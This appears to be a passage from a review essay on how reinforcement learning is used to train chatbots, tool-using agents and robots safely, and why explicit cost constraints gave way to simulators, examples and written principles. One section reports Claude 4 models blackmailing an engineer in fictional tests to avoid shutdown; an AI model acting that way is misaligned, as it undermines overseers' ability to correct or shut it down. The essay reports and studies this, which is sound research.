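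Developers used RL to train chatbots without letting a partly trained model experiment on the public. They collected human judgements, trained a reward model to predict them, and used it to train the language model on stored prompts. Chatbots were therefore not a clear example of the move out of simulators forecast for RL in 2019, although that forecast applied especially to systems that interact with people.

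Training a language model can still harm people. Crowdworkers for Safe RLHF had to read the harmful answers they labelled, and Dai and colleagues arranged regular meetings to support their mental health. But a dangerous answer scored only by a cost model injures nobody, while a robot's collision can injure someone.

Agents that use tools also learn largely in artificial settings. *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a sandbox, an isolated environment that imitates real tools, including ones that return malicious instructions. In *Beyond Task Completion* (2026), Kang, Yin and colleagues automatically generate computer tasks, then make risky versions with the same goal. The agent should finish the task if there is a safe way to do so and refuse otherwise.

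Ray and colleagues' concern applies most literally to robots, whose real-world experience often comes from people. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) explains that vision-language-action models usually learn from recorded demonstrations, including some in which a person operates the robot remotely. It notes that RL on physical robots is expensive and that unsafe exploration has consequences that text generation does not. The SafeVLA researchers trained their policy in simulation for 15 to 25 million steps before trying it on a real two-armed robot. They reported that it avoided obstacles much as it had in simulation, but gave no success rate or safety cost for that trial.

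Some agents, such as Vignola and colleagues' race car, do explore in the physical world, but the examples here are evidence against the forecast of a general shift to real-world training by 2026. Better simulators, recorded demonstrations and learned models of human judgement met much of the need that was expected to drive that shift. They also make Safety Gym's cost rate, which includes accidents during training, less relevant.

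### How leading companies train agents

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic responded when its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional test scenarios to avoid being shut down. Almost all of the models' training against harmful behaviour had consisted of conversations without tools, so it had not prepared them to act as agents.

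In Anthropic's current approach, the model first trains on documents about Claude's constitution, a written account of the values and character the company wants Claude to have. It then trains on examples of good responses to difficult questions, and finally in a variety of RL environments. These stages do not include a numerical limit on a cost function.

The experiments suggest why Anthropic preferred explanations to a list of forbidden acts. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant declining to misbehave lowered its average rate of misbehaviour in three similar tests only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the ethical reasons for declining, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of examples, in which the assistant advised users about their own dilemmas, worked equally well and led to better behaviour in a broader assessment.

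This result is relevant to constraints because a cost function for blackmail could be as narrow as the first set of examples. A model might learn to avoid blackmail in familiar situations and still sabotage a project in an unfamiliar one. However, Kutasov and colleagues trained models on examples in these experiments and did not test a cost limit, so the comparison is only an analogy.

Microsoft's *Fara-1.5* (2026) describes an agent that operates a computer and is trained to refuse harmful tasks and to stop and ask the user at critical points. In Microsoft's own interface, the agent works in an isolated browser, and users can inspect its actions or stop it at any time. These are constraints in the everyday sense, but the safety measures Microsoft lists do not include a limit on average cost.

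Earlier chatbots combined several objectives in the reward. Dai and colleagues write that the developers of Meta's Llama 2 had to adjust the balance between helpfulness and safety by hand. Moskovitz and colleagues cite a 2022 DeepMind dialogue agent among systems that used a fixed weighted sum of several reward models.

These accounts cover only a few systems, and none is a complete training recipe. OpenAI, Google or the companies described here may use explicit constraints in unpublished work. Ray and colleagues proposed in 2019 that a separate cost limit should be the standard way to specify safety. The published methods instead control behaviour through examples, written principles, mixed rewards and supervision during use.
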